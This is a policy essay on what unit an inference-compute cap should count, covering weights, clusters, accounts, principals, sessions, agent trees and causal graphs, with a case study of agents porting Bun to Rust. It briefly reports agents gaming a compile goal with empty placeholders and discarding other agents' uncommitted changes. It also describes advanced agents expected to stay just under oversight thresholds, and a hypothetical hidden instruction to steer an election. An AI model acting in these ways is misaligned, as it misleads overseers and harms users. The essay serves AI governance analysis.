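Intended purpose can distinguish systems with narrow uses, such as the European Commission's example of a corporate assistant that helps one department with certain documents. But a general chatbot's purpose covers both homework and research, so it doesn't separate a schoolchild's use from a firm's. Providers also write the purposes themselves. At present they have little reason to describe one product as ten systems, since that could mean ten sets of paperwork, but under an inference cap it would also mean ten times the allowance. They could do this without writing anything false. A project with twelve million agents might well include literature searches, programming and testing, and its owner could document each as a system with its own purpose.

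Counting by deployer would fix part of this, because the research firm would be one unit whichever software it used. But under Article 3(4) a person who uses a system for private, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer, so consumers would need a separate rule. A company with thousands of employees working on unrelated things would also count as one unit. The cap would then apply to customers, and the Act's definition of a system would no longer determine what counts as one unit.

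The Act also excludes unreleased models that developers use solely for research, development and prototyping (*Recital 97*), although its duties apply once a model is on the market. In AI 2027's scenario, a laboratory sets a million copies of an unreleased model to work on its own research. A cap that borrowed the Act's term "general-purpose AI model" might miss such a project, even though it is among those that would most worry supporters of a cap.

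Sun and colleagues suggest that when no existing technical term fits what a regulation needs to cover, lawmakers may do better to coin a new one than to use one that fits poorly. An inference cap could still use the Act's terms "provider" and "deployer" to determine who must report and who is responsible, but it would need its own term for the computations it adds together.

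## Candidate units for adding up inference compute

A regulator could add up inference compute for any of at least seven units: the set of weights, the chip cluster, the provider's fleet, the customer account, the principal, the session or the agent tree. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of them for this purpose, so the definitions, test cases and figures below are illustrations, not anyone's proposal.

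For each unit, the regulator would estimate each included session's FLOP/s from its tokens, as before, and add up the results. The units differ only in which sessions they include. A law would also have to set an averaging period, perhaps a minute, because a session's speed changes from second to second.

### Who could observe each unit

If the unit is a set of weights, the sum includes every session run on those weights anywhere. The developer of a closed model can calculate this from its own logs and those of any cloud company that serves the model. These logs need to record only the model's name and the number of tokens. For an open-weight model, nobody could calculate the sum, because nobody has a list of everyone running it. The law would also need a rule for fine-tuned copies, like the one in the EU's guidelines.

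If the unit is a chip cluster, meaning a group of chips in one building or on one fast network, the sum includes everything those chips run. The building's operator can observe this without knowing anything about the users, and so can an inspector who knows how many chips there are, how busy they are and how they connect. But clusters suit training better than inference. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that inference doesn't require the large, centralised infrastructure of a big training run. Under a cluster rule, a project spread over twenty small sites would get twenty allowances.

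The provider knows the total for its fleet, and an inspector could check it against chip purchases and electricity bills. Many providers rent their chips from a cloud company, which knows about the hardware but not the sessions. A laboratory's own research agents don't serve customers, so the fleet excludes them unless the law includes them.

A customer account covers the sessions that a provider bills to one customer. Counting it requires only billing records, not access to what the customer wrote.

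A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf sessions run. It may have several accounts with several providers, in which case no single provider can see its total compute, and someone would have to verify identities and match them across companies. Ansari discusses extending know-your-customer rules, the kind of identity checks that banks make, from training to inference. Customers who rent chips for training are usually large and easy to identify, but inference customers send vast numbers of small requests, often through automated programs. For a group of companies, the law would also need a test of who controls whom.

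*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests tracing agents to their principals by giving each agent an unforgeable cryptographic ID tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Any agents it helps create would also be linked to that owner. The scheme is designed for a controlled market in which agents must register before they can trade, so it would be harder to apply to agents on the open internet.

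With an ordinary API, the customer's program often resends the whole conversation with each request, so the provider may not know for certain whether two requests belong to the same session. But a provider that uses caching has to recognise repeated text, so it already has most of the information it needs to link the requests.

An agent tree begins with an agent started by a person or an ordinary program. The software that starts the other agents can record the tree. If the customer wrote that software, the provider may see only separate streams of requests from one account. To add up the tree's compute, the provider would need each request to include the ID of the agent that started the sender, and would have to trust the customer to report these IDs honestly.

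### What philosophers count as one AI

Philosophers and AI researchers have asked what a person is talking to when they talk to a language model, and their answers overlap with these units. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes another research group's list of six ways to draw the boundary of an AI self: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the model plus the software around it.

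The philosopher David Chalmers instead argues that people talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads", according to the announcement of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) explains his reasoning. Chalmers rules out the weights because they are only numbers and compute nothing by themselves. He rules out a particular set of chips because providers spread conversations over several chips and move them around. He also rules out one model's continuous handling of a conversation, because the provider can switch models halfway through and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. The remaining candidate is the thread, a chain of steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the step before.

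This suggests that a law should define a session by the history that passes from one step to the next, rather than by the model or the chips. Otherwise a provider could create a new unit by sending the next message to a different model. Congdon notes that some versions of GPT-5 already switch models this way. He objects that a provider could in principle switch models at every token, so he thinks threads exist, if at all, only at the level of single tokens. This may be a good objection to the thread as an account of identity, but it doesn't matter much for counting, because a regulator can add up a conversation's tokens whichever model produced them.

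Threads can also branch. If an agent passes its whole history to ten helpers, all ten continue the same conversation. A session rule would have to settle whether a regulator should count one session or ten, which Chalmers's account doesn't do by itself.

Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* compares AI with Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Pando can be counted as one organism or 47,000, depending on the purpose. Kulveit considers the conversation, the weights, the model family, the character and all AIs together as possible individuals. Character would make a poor legal unit because the same weights can support many characters, so a provider could change the count with a few lines of instructions. Kulveit also thinks fine-tuning could probably move a character to different weights.

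Kulveit also makes the best case for counting by weights, though he isn't writing about caps. Similar models might coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. If so, twelve million separate chats with one model might be less independent than they look. Kulveit argues from decision theory and analogy, and doesn't measure whether models do this. The argument also applies to different models with similar training, so it doesn't limit the unit to a single set of weights. A speed limit would also be poorly suited to preventing coordination that needs no communication.

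Sharing weights is also neither necessary nor sufficient for two AIs to work as a team. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* describes a hypothetical developer training Claude and GPT to take turns in one conversation, with a single reward for both. They would have different weights but would learn to work as one player. A developer could also reward two sessions of GPT for solving two halves of a maths problem, or train two sessions of one model with no common aim.

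### Five test cases

To compare the units, suppose each session generates 50 tokens a second on the model with 100 billion active parameters, which takes 10^13 FLOP/s, not counting the compute for processing input.

1. A chatbot has a billion users. If each keeps the model writing for about 17 minutes a day, spread evenly around the clock, twelve million sessions run at once and use 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The provider spreads them over ten clusters of equal size.
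2. A firm runs a thousand agents on one goal, using 10^16 FLOP/s. It buys access through one account with the chatbot's provider and uses the same model, and one coordinating agent starts all the others.
3. One person has an assistant that is always on. It has nine helpers, so it uses 10^14 FLOP/s, through one account with the same provider.
4. A laboratory runs 30,000 research agents on an unreleased model in a cluster of its own, like Anthropic's agents in August 2026. Together they use 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Its staff start them in 3,000 trees of ten.
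5. Five hundred unrelated firms run the same published weights on their own chips. Each has 24,000 employees chatting separately at once and uses 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so all five hundred together use 1.2 × 10^20.

The table gives the speed, in FLOP/s, that the regulator would compare with Aguirre's cap of 10^20. The last row gives the compute working together on one thing, as a benchmark.

| Unit | Billion-user chatbot | Firm's thousand agents | Always-on assistant | Laboratory's agents | Five hundred firms |
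|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Chip cluster | 1.2 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^17 | 2.4 × 10^17 |
| Provider's fleet | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^20 | not covered | 2.4 × 10^17 |
| Customer account | 10^13 | 10^16 | 10^14 | no account | no account |
| Principal | 10^13 | 10^16 | 10^14 | 3 × 10^17 | 2.4 × 10^17 |
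| Session | 10^13 | 10^13 | 10^13 | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Agent tree | 10^13 | 10^16 | 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^13 |
| Benchmark | 10^13 | 10^16 | 10^14 | 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^13 |

Adding up compute by weights, cluster or fleet counts too much, because unrelated users share them. The person with the assistant would be counted as part of a system that uses over a million times as much compute as anything the assistant does. Adding up by weights is especially harsh on the five hundred firms. Together they would break the law, although each uses less than 0.25% of the cap and cannot know what the other 499 are doing.

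Sessions count too little whenever agents work together. The thousand agents come out the same size as one user's chat.

Accounts and principals do much better, matching the benchmark for the chatbot, the firm and the assistant. Their main weakness is large organisations. A principal rule adds together 24,000 employees' unrelated chats, and an account rule would do the same if the firms bought access from a provider. Accounts also miss everyone who runs a model on their own chips, including the laboratory and all five hundred firms.

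Counting by agent tree matches the benchmark in every case except perhaps the laboratory's. There, the tree rule's figure of 10^14 is right if the 3,000 trees are doing unrelated experiments, but 3,000 times too low if they are all helping to build the next model. The table doesn't show which description is better, and the people running the laboratory might disagree about it.

At the proposed cap, only the units that count too much put anyone over the limit. This happens with the chatbot and the five hundred firms, and in both cases the people counted together are strangers to one another. Units that count too little would start to matter if the cap fell or the groups grew. A law already in force that counted by session would then let a single project grow without limit.

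### A real project with one goal

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner carried out a smaller version of the firm's project on Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript that he created and Anthropic bought in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated more than 535,000 lines of its code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and about 50 workflows. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote code, two looked for faults in it and another corrected them. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. Sumner, who now works for Anthropic, estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year.

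He also gives token counts, which allow a rough estimate of the compute. The agents processed 5.9 billion input tokens in full, read another 72 billion from cache and wrote 690 million. If we leave out the cached tokens and assume the 100-billion-parameter model, because Anthropic doesn't publish Fable 5's size, the total is about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or an average of 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s over 11 days. At that rate, about 70,000 such projects could run at once under Aguirre's cap. The peak rate must have been higher, because the work came in bursts. About 92% of the input came from cache, and counting those tokens in full would make the estimate twelve times as large, so a cap would need a rule about them.

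The project had one purpose and one person in charge, yet most units would miscount it. Counting by session would split it into many small systems, even though separate sessions were part of the method. Sumner's reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Counting by weights would combine the project with whatever else Anthropic was doing with the unreleased model. The agents worked on a rented Amazon machine, but the model presumably ran elsewhere, on chips shared with other users.

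Under an agent-tree rule, the count depends on who started the workflows. There were about 50 trees, with at most four running at a time, if Sumner started each workflow himself, but only one if he asked a single Claude session to launch them all. The code, cost and compute could be the same in both cases. Even if the workflows were separate trees, they depended on each other, because some wrote a porting guide and a table of memory rules that later ones had to follow. They also interfered with one another early on, when several agents sharing one copy of the code ran commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes. Sumner had to forbid these commands and split the agents between four copies.

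Counting by principal works if the principal is Sumner. But he was working for Anthropic, and if the company is the principal, the regulator adds his 64 agents to its others, about 30,000 by August, and gets a total hundreds of times too large for this project. So "the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent runs" is ambiguous for almost anyone with an employer.

The unit could instead be all agents that pursue one task, whoever started them. This gives the natural answer, one system, but only because we know from Sumner's account that the task was to port Bun. A regulator looking at one workflow would have seen agents fixing compiler errors.

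### The account as a working unit

The customer account has a practical advantage over the other units because companies already use it to limit speed. Businesses that sell API access to models restrict how many tokens a customer can process per minute. OpenAI and Anthropic apply these limits to a whole organisation, so a customer can't get a larger allowance by issuing more access keys. Consumer subscriptions limit usage for each person's account.

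A limit of this kind is already close to an inference cap and differs only in its units. On the 100-billion-parameter model, 30 million tokens a minute is 10^17 FLOP/s, or 0.1% of Aguirre's cap. A provider could convert tokens to FLOP using the size of each model, which it knows even if the public doesn't. It would also have to add up a customer's use across models, since providers commonly set a separate limit for each one, and decide how to count cached input.

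Rate limits show that providers can measure and restrict accounts in real time, at the scale of the largest services, but not that accounts are the right unit for safety. Providers set the limits to share out scarce chips and prevent abuse, and a customer who wants a higher limit can often get one by spending more. Providers also can't limit accounts they don't know about. If a firm opens ten accounts under ten names, or splits its use among three vendors, each provider sees only modest customers.

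The provider also has to want to enforce the limit. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for overseeing inference and finds that fifteen already have commercial technology in production. But he says they are ready only when the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capabilities. No mechanism is adequate against a state-level operator who doesn't want to comply. That includes account limits, which depend on the provider's own records.

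### Why coordinated agents might count as one

There are two main arguments for adding up the agents that work together, even if they use different accounts, chips or models.

Most safety work looks for dangerous abilities in a single model, but Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear in a group of weaker agents. They call this a patchwork AGI. In their example, a group of agents writes a report on a company's finances that none of them could have written alone. One agent searches for news and filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse the trends, and a coordinating agent puts the results together. Agents can also exchange information very quickly, and copies of one model may have fewer conflicting aims than a human team. Tomašev and colleagues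 therefore think that a group's intelligence may grow with the number of agents and how much they interact, if there is enough compute.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which discusses the patchwork hypothesis, describes a gap between checking each agent's safety and assuring the safety of the whole system. A cap on each session would leave the same gap, because it would not limit the total compute of a system that runs many sessions.

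The patchwork AGI is a hypothesis, though, and the example depends more on agents having different skills and tools than on their total speed. Four well-chosen agents might be more capable than a thousand identical ones that use 250 times the compute. The Bun port is better evidence that groups achieve things, since the reviewing agents caught serious faults in code that compiled and looked plausible. But Sumner didn't compare the group with a single agent given the same number of tokens, so we can't tell how much using a group helped.

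Tomašev and colleagues also think a patchwork AGI could emerge without a central coordinator, as agents with different owners borrow or buy each other's skills. Nobody would have started or directed all of these agents, so there would be no agent tree to count. They recommend that no single agent, orchestrator, owner or collective hold an outsized share of compute. This covers several units at once, but they don't propose a numerical limit for any of them.

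The second argument is that the agents act in the world as a group. It makes little sense to ask which of Sumner's agents ported Bun. Tomašev and colleagues note that company law similarly holds the firm liable as a single legal person, instead of each employee. An older proposal for slowing the growth of AI training, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, also adds up the training compute of models that someone combines into "a single cohesive model", though it doesn't define "cohesive".

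Ord gives a reason to count total compute. If models improve by using a hundred times more compute on each task, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run a hundredth as many copies, or run the same number a hundred times more slowly. He says both options reduce the human-equivalent work done per day by the same amount. On this view, capping the speed of each copy without limiting the number of copies does not limit the total work.

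How compute is divided among agents also matters. A hundred agents can't always do in one day what one agent does in a hundred days, because some steps have to wait for others. Sumner had to stop his agents from overwriting each other's work before the extra ones were useful. If the worry is that an AI could act too fast for people to respond, one session running a thousand times faster than normal may be worse than a thousand ordinary ones. Both add up to the same FLOP/s, so a regulator who counts by group might also want a limit on each session.

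### Goals are hard to observe and hardware is not

The most serious difficulty with counting by coordination is finding out which agents are coordinating. Chip logs don't record agents' goals. The agents' instructions may state a goal, but a regulator would have to read them, which raises privacy problems, and the stated goal may not match the one the agents pursue. When Sumner told his agents to get all the code to compile, for example, they began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders.

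A regulator could group agents by their connections instead of their goals. Tomašev and colleagues suggest mapping which agents interact and searching for clusters that are becoming a stable "intelligence core". This requires records of who communicates with whom, which are less intrusive than the messages themselves. But they acknowledge that existing methods, developed for human social networks, would need extending because agents can be deleted and restarted, copied, or hidden behind proxies. Groups can also coordinate without communicating, and they cite research showing that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market. They expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they recommend hidden thresholds that change. Such thresholds are hard to reconcile with a legal limit, which companies must know in order to obey.

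Hardware is much easier to inspect than a shared purpose, because an inspector can count chips and a hundred thousand of them are harder to hide. This makes Aguirre's shortcut of counting the whole cluster appealing, even though it adds together the compute of unrelated users.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by counting chips first. A group of agents can't compute faster than the chips it runs on, so if a company's chips are together rated below 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, no session, account or agent tree running only on those chips can exceed the cap. The regulator needs no information about users to establish this. A hardware count would clear each of the five hundred firms. The regulator would have to work out which sessions belong together only at companies with more chips, and there are probably few of them.

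A project spread over several companies could still avoid the cap, even if each company were under the limit. When the engineering firm splits its agents among three vendors, each vendor could truthfully report that none of its customers exceeded the limit. Only someone who knew that the three accounts belonged to one project could add up their compute.

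## Counting every computation that could have changed an output

A regulator could start from an output and trace back all the computation that went into it, without having to decide which accounts belong together. The engineering firm's three accounts would count together if agents on all three contributed to one result, regardless of vendor. Aguirre describes a method like this in Appendix A of his essay. It seems to be the most precise published answer to what a compute limit should count, though it is less than a page long. He offers it as an example and wants a standards body, such as NIST, to write the detailed rules.

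### Aguirre's definitions

The compute causal graph of an output is the set of digital computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. It includes the computations that generated the output, prepared the input, and trained the model. If an AI produced any of that input, the computations behind the AI's work are traced back too, and so on. The tracing stops where a human "has provided a significant change to the input". Aguirre also wants the count to be conservative, so an earlier computation that could physically have affected the output counts unless there is a clear reason to think it didn't.

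Training compute is the total compute in the causal graph of a neural network, including data preparation and fine-tuning. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation, the compute used to train the larger model also counts.

Output compute is the total in the causal graph of one output, including the training compute of every network that contributed.

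The inference compute rate compares one output with the next:

rate = (output compute of the new output − output compute of the previous one) ÷ time between them.

Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would apply to this rate.

### A chat, a hundred subagents and fifty attempts

The illustrative examples below use the model with 100 billion active parameters, writing 50 tokens a second, with an assumed training compute of 10^26 FLOP.

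A user asks a question and the model writes a 500-token reply, about a page. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* treats that as a fairly high estimate for a typical reply. Leaving out the tokens of the question, writing the reply takes 10^14 FLOP. Adding the 10^26 FLOP used in training makes its output compute 10^26 + 10^14 FLOP. The tracing stops at the question because a person wrote it. If the user asks a follow-up, the model takes its first reply into account when it writes another 500 tokens, so the second reply's output compute is 10^26 + 2 × 10^14 FLOP. The training compute is in both totals, so the difference between them is 10^14 FLOP. If the second reply comes ten seconds after the first, the rate is 10^13 FLOP/s. Other people's chats don't count, as long as nothing in them could have changed this reply.

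In January 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a model that can direct up to 100 subagents at once, according to its *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*. By April the limit was 300, according to *Agent Swarm*. Suppose a lead agent starts 100 subagents, each of which writes 10,000 tokens in 200 seconds and returns a 500-token summary. The subagents use 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The lead agent uses about 10^16 FLOP to read the summaries and 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token report. All of this computation is in the report's causal graph, because a different finding by any subagent could have changed the report. The whole job takes about 220 seconds, so it runs at nearly 10^15 FLOP/s, about a hundred times the chat's rate.

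In the last example, a system writes 50 attempts at an answer in parallel, each 2,000 tokens long. A copy of the model then reads them all and picks the best. Writing the attempts takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP, and so does reading them. If the process takes 50 seconds, the rate is 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The user sees only the chosen attempt, and writing it took 1% of the compute. The 49 rejected attempts also count because the system would have chosen one of them if it had been better.

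| Example | Compute in the graph, without training | Compute spent writing the final text | Time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply in a chat | 10^14 FLOP | 10^14 FLOP | 10 s | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Report on 100 subagents' work | 2.1 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^14 | 220 s | 10^15 |
| Best of 50 attempts | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^14 | 50 s | 8 × 10^14 |

The causal method handles these cases well. It counts unrelated users' computation separately, and it adds up the computation of agents that contribute to one result, even if they run on different models, chips or accounts.

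This rule works much less well for agents that never combine their results. Each subagent's output depends on the lead agent's instructions and its own work, but not on the work of the other 99. If the subagents sent emails or traded shares under a common plan without reporting back, no output would have a rate above 10^13 FLOP/s. Twelve million agents could carry out one plan this way and count as twelve million small systems, whereas an agent-tree rule would add up their compute. This is a serious gap, because a large group can act quickly without producing a joint report.

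### Attempts that a person rejects

Aguirre makes an exception for developers who train several models and discard some "on the basis of human judgment". The discarded models don't count towards the training or output compute of the model the developer keeps. He doesn't mention discarded answers, but if the same exception applied to them, and a person instead of a model picked the best of the 50 attempts, only the winner's 4 × 10^14 FLOP would count, even though writing all the attempts took fifty times as much compute.

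All 50 attempts could have changed the result, because a better attempt might have won whether a person or a machine was choosing. The exception therefore doesn't follow from the causal test. It doesn't quite follow from the human cut-off either, because the person chooses one of the attempts without changing any of them. The person also contributes very little, since a choice among 50 options carries less than six bits of information.

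Other proposals for counting training compute are stricter. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), if a developer generates 100 samples of non-public synthetic training data and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because all of it was necessary to create those ten. The guidelines don't distinguish between human and machine selection. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that excluding discarded branches of a project would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work. (Schreier works at the institute that Aguirre heads.) The same loophole would be easier to use for inference, because a company could have an employee click on the winning answer.

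### Outputs and intervals

Aguirre doesn't define how long an output is. In the chat, the user might think for five minutes before asking the follow-up. The chips run equally fast however outputs are counted, but if each reply is one output, the interval is 310 seconds and the rate falls to about 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s. If each token is an output, the rate while the model is writing is still 10^13 FLOP/s.

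A larger problem is that output compute can jump. Suppose a provider switches the conversation to a different model, which also took 10^26 FLOP to train. The second model's training enters the causal graph with its first reply. If that reply takes ten seconds, the formula gives one person's chat a rate of 10^25 FLOP/s, 100,000 times the cap. Aguirre probably doesn't intend this, since he also describes the rate as "the compute used to produce the next output", which could exclude training. But stored work causes a similar jump. The agents that ported Bun used about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP over 11 days. If a new agent reads their code and replies ten seconds later, its rate would be 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, over the cap, unless Sumner's part in the project is enough to stop the tracing.

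One possible fix, an illustration that is not in Aguirre's appendix, is to find the busiest minute in an output's causal graph, excluding training, and divide that minute's compute by 60 to get a rate per second. The chat stays at or below 10^13 FLOP/s even if the provider switches models. The 100 subagents come to about 10^15 FLOP/s whether the lead agent reads their summaries immediately or a day later. The rate could also never exceed the speed of the chips that did the work.

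Aguirre's other cap limits the total compute behind any output to 10^27 FLOP. A group of agents running at exactly 10^20 FLOP/s, each building on the others' results, would use up what remained of that total after training in 104 days. A significant human change to the input would presumably restart the count, so how long the agents could run depends heavily on which changes count as significant.

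### What a significant human change is

The tracing needs a cut-off. A person who reads one AI's answer and then asks another AI a question links the two, because a different answer might have led to a different question. Years of one person's chats would otherwise join into a single causal graph, along with the chats of everyone that person had talked to. The cut-off also suits Aguirre's purpose, since he worries most about AI that acts without people.

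However, he doesn't say how much a person must change. Suppose an employee corrects one sentence in each of the 100 summaries before the lead agent reads them. If that is enough to exclude the subagents' work, the report's causal graph shrinks to about 5% of its former size. One employee could make the corrections in perhaps an hour, and the report would be nearly the same.

The problem also arises outside compute accounting. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which proposes safeguards for AI agents that do AI research, says the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre describes meaningful human control as people being "deeply and centrally involved in what the system is doing", a test that a quick correction would fail. That may help, but a regulator would have to judge each case, and Aguirre wants the limits to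 be as unambiguous as possible.

The European Commission's guidelines suggest a clearer rule. Training compute doesn't count if it improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", as when exploratory research teaches engineers a better technique. Applied to inference, tracing would stop at an employee who read the summaries and then wrote a fresh brief, but not at one who forwarded them with corrections. This rule is easier to apply, but an employee could retype the summaries, and an inspector would have to read the documents to notice.

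### Stopping at a date instead

*Compute Thresholds*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, proposes a similar recursive count without any human cut-off. It sets two thresholds on the size of a training run's compute graph. Government or international inspectors would have to oversee any run above the lower threshold and could pause it. Runs above the higher threshold would be forbidden by default. According to a comment under the post, if a developer fine-tunes model X to make Y, and then fine-tunes Y to make Z, all three training runs count towards Z's limit.

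A developer doesn't have to trace the computation behind inputs that are random numbers, or behind data that provably existed before September 2021 and is in random order. The post doesn't explain the date, but September 2021 is more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so much less of the text on the web would have come from language models. The order presumably has to be random because a carefully chosen order could carry the results of earlier computation.

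A date is much easier to check than a significant human change. The post doesn't cover inference, though, and a date suits inference less well than training because a user's question is nearly always new, while a developer could in principle train a model entirely on old data. The proposal also limits only total compute, so it has no equivalent of Aguirre's rate and doesn't need to define an interval.

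The tracing could also stop at public material. The European Commission excludes the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data because that data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Casper and colleagues exempt openly available resources, partly because records of their origins are often inconsistent. They suggest still counting a developer's own recent releases, perhaps those from the last six months, so that it couldn't publish a half-finished model to avoid counting the compute behind it.

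A cap on inference would need a rule like this as soon as agents searched the web. If the 49 rejected attempts count, so does the compute used to write every AI-written page that the search engine did not return, because any of those pages might have ranked higher and changed the answer if it had been better. Nobody knows how much compute produced those pages. But if anything public were exempt, a firm's agents could exchange messages on a public website, and their compute would no longer be added together.

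### Who could reconstruct the graph

In the example of the 100 subagents, the firm that wrote the software could reconstruct most of the graph from its logs, but the model's provider might not know which results the lead agent used. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has noted that many large companies already track compute by project, though without a common standard.

A cloud company that rents out the chips knows even less about the links between computations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that such companies estimate how much compute each customer uses. Like a count of chips, the estimate could show that a small customer is under the cap, but not how a large customer's total divides into separate projects.

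The certificates in Aguirre's plan would let one company pass its figures to the next, but adding two totals counts any computation they share twice. Each of the 100 subagents' summaries would have a certificate for just over 10^26 FLOP, nearly all of it from training the same model. A program that added the certificates would get about 10^28, ten times Aguirre's cap on total compute, although the correct total is about 10^26. To prevent this, the certificates would have to identify the computations as well as give their size, which would reveal more about what companies and their customers are doing.

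### The cluster shortcut and the assumption of dependence

Aguirre's shortcut of using the whole cluster's speed avoids this tracing. It is right if the cluster is working on one problem, because then nearly every computation could affect the final answer. For example, a laboratory might try to solve a hard problem with thousands of agents that share their findings.

Aguirre's shortcut is badly wrong for a chat service. With twelve million people chatting at once, his definition gives 10^13 FLOP/s for each reply if the chats are independent, while the shortcut gives at least 1.2 × 10^20. These figures differ by a factor of at least twelve million, whereas the European Commission allows developers a 30% margin of error when they estimate training compute. Aguirre doesn't discuss shared clusters. The most charitable reading is that he had in mind a cluster running a single job. On that reading,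 the shortcut gives only an upper limit on shared hardware, provided the work stays on that cluster.

But his instruction to assume dependence makes the conflict harder to resolve. The chats share chips, so one may physically affect another. Requests in the same batch can slightly alter each other's arithmetic, and a provider that trains on its users' conversations creates a slower link between them. Under the appendix, the provider needs a clear reason to think these effects don't matter. Aguirre doesn't say what counts as a clear reason, or whether a change in the last decimal place is too small to count. If a provider can't give such a reason, its twelve million chats belong to one causal graph, and the definition gives roughly the same answer as the shortcut.

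## When user sessions are independent enough to be counted separately

The case for exempting mass chat services from an inference cap is that each reply depends on what one person typed, and other users contribute nothing to it. If the twelve million simultaneous users in the earlier example became twenty-four million, the service would use twice the compute, but no user's assistant would become faster or more capable. By contrast, a research firm that doubles its agents from a thousand to two thousand may well finish its project sooner. If a cap is meant to limit how powerful or fast one AI can become, there is therefore reason to add up the agents' compute but not the chats'.

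Telephone calls aren't always separate, though. A conference call joins several lines, and a thousand callers who read one script for one employer are running a campaign even if they never speak to each other. So the exemption needs conditions, but nobody seems to have published a set for this purpose, and the conditions and test cases here are illustrations. Sessions would count separately if no channel connects them, they share no instruction or goal, they have different principals, and they can't write to a shared store.

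### Cases in which only one condition fails

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent haggles with a supplier's sales agent by exchanging messages. The agents have different principals and opposed goals, and they share no store, so they break only the rule against channels. Each agent's offers depend on the other's, so Aguirre's causal graph would include both. But they are no more a team than two people haggling in a market, and counting together all the agents that trade this way would make a whole marketplace one system. A channel between sessions is a reason for a regulator to check what passes through it, but it isn't enough to show that the sessions belong together.

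Sessions can share a goal without communicating. Suppose a chatbot's provider adds a hidden instruction to all twelve million of its sessions, telling the model to steer users towards one candidate in an election. The users are strangers, and the sessions exchange nothing and write nothing down, yet they all pursue the same aim. The common-goal condition can't cover every shared instruction, because providers commonly give all their sessions the same opening text about tone and safety. It should cover instructions whose aim takes a great many sessions to achieve, such as swinging an election, but not those whose aim a single session can achieve, such as being polite. A regulator could look for the instructions it covers by reading the provider's standing text, without opening any user's conversation.

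Suppose an analyst opens a thousand sessions, gives each a question that makes sense on its own, and combines the answers into a single plan. The questions mention no common aim, and no session has access to the others. The records connect the sessions only through their shared principal, as they do for the earlier firm whose 24,000 employees chat about unrelated matters. A law could make an exception for such firms, much as some commodity trading rules treat one owner's independently run accounts separately, but applying it would require evidence from outside the sessions.

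Finally, suppose coding agents from two hundred unrelated companies read and edit one public collection of programming notes. The agents have different goals and never message each other. If one agent records a faulty fix, it can change what the others do a month after that agent's session has ended. A regulator who looked only at sessions running at the same time would miss this. A service that remembers its users or retrains on their chats creates a similar store of information.

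Session isolation means that nothing done in one session can affect another. It rules out the channel and the shared store, but not the election campaign or the analyst's plan, whose sessions could be perfectly isolated. Isolation is therefore only half of what the exemption needs, though computer security has studied that half for decades.

### Non-interference

In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a strict form of isolation called non-interference. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see. To check this, take any sequence of commands that both groups might give, delete the first group's commands, and run the rest. If A is the group that might interfere and B is the group that might notice, the requirement is that, for every possible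 sequence,

what B sees after the full sequence = what B sees after the sequence without A's commands.

For a chat service, B could be a child who asks why the sky is blue, and A everyone else. Models choose their words partly at random, so the equation requires each possible reply to the child to have the same probability if the provider deletes all the other users' requests and runs the service again. This must also hold for sequences of requests in which other users deliberately try to get a message through to the child, which a provider can't establish by testing the service on an ordinary day's traffic.

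Taken literally, the requirement also covers how long a reply takes. Any service that shares chips between users would fail it, because replies slow down when many people use the service at once. The telephone network would fail too, since other people's calls can prevent a caller from getting through. To comply fully, a provider would have to give each user separate chips, or fixed time slots that stay empty when the user is silent, and would lose most of the savings from serving many users together. A law could instead let other users affect how soon a reply arrives but not the probabilities of what it says, with a small tolerance for the rounding differences that arise in shared batches.

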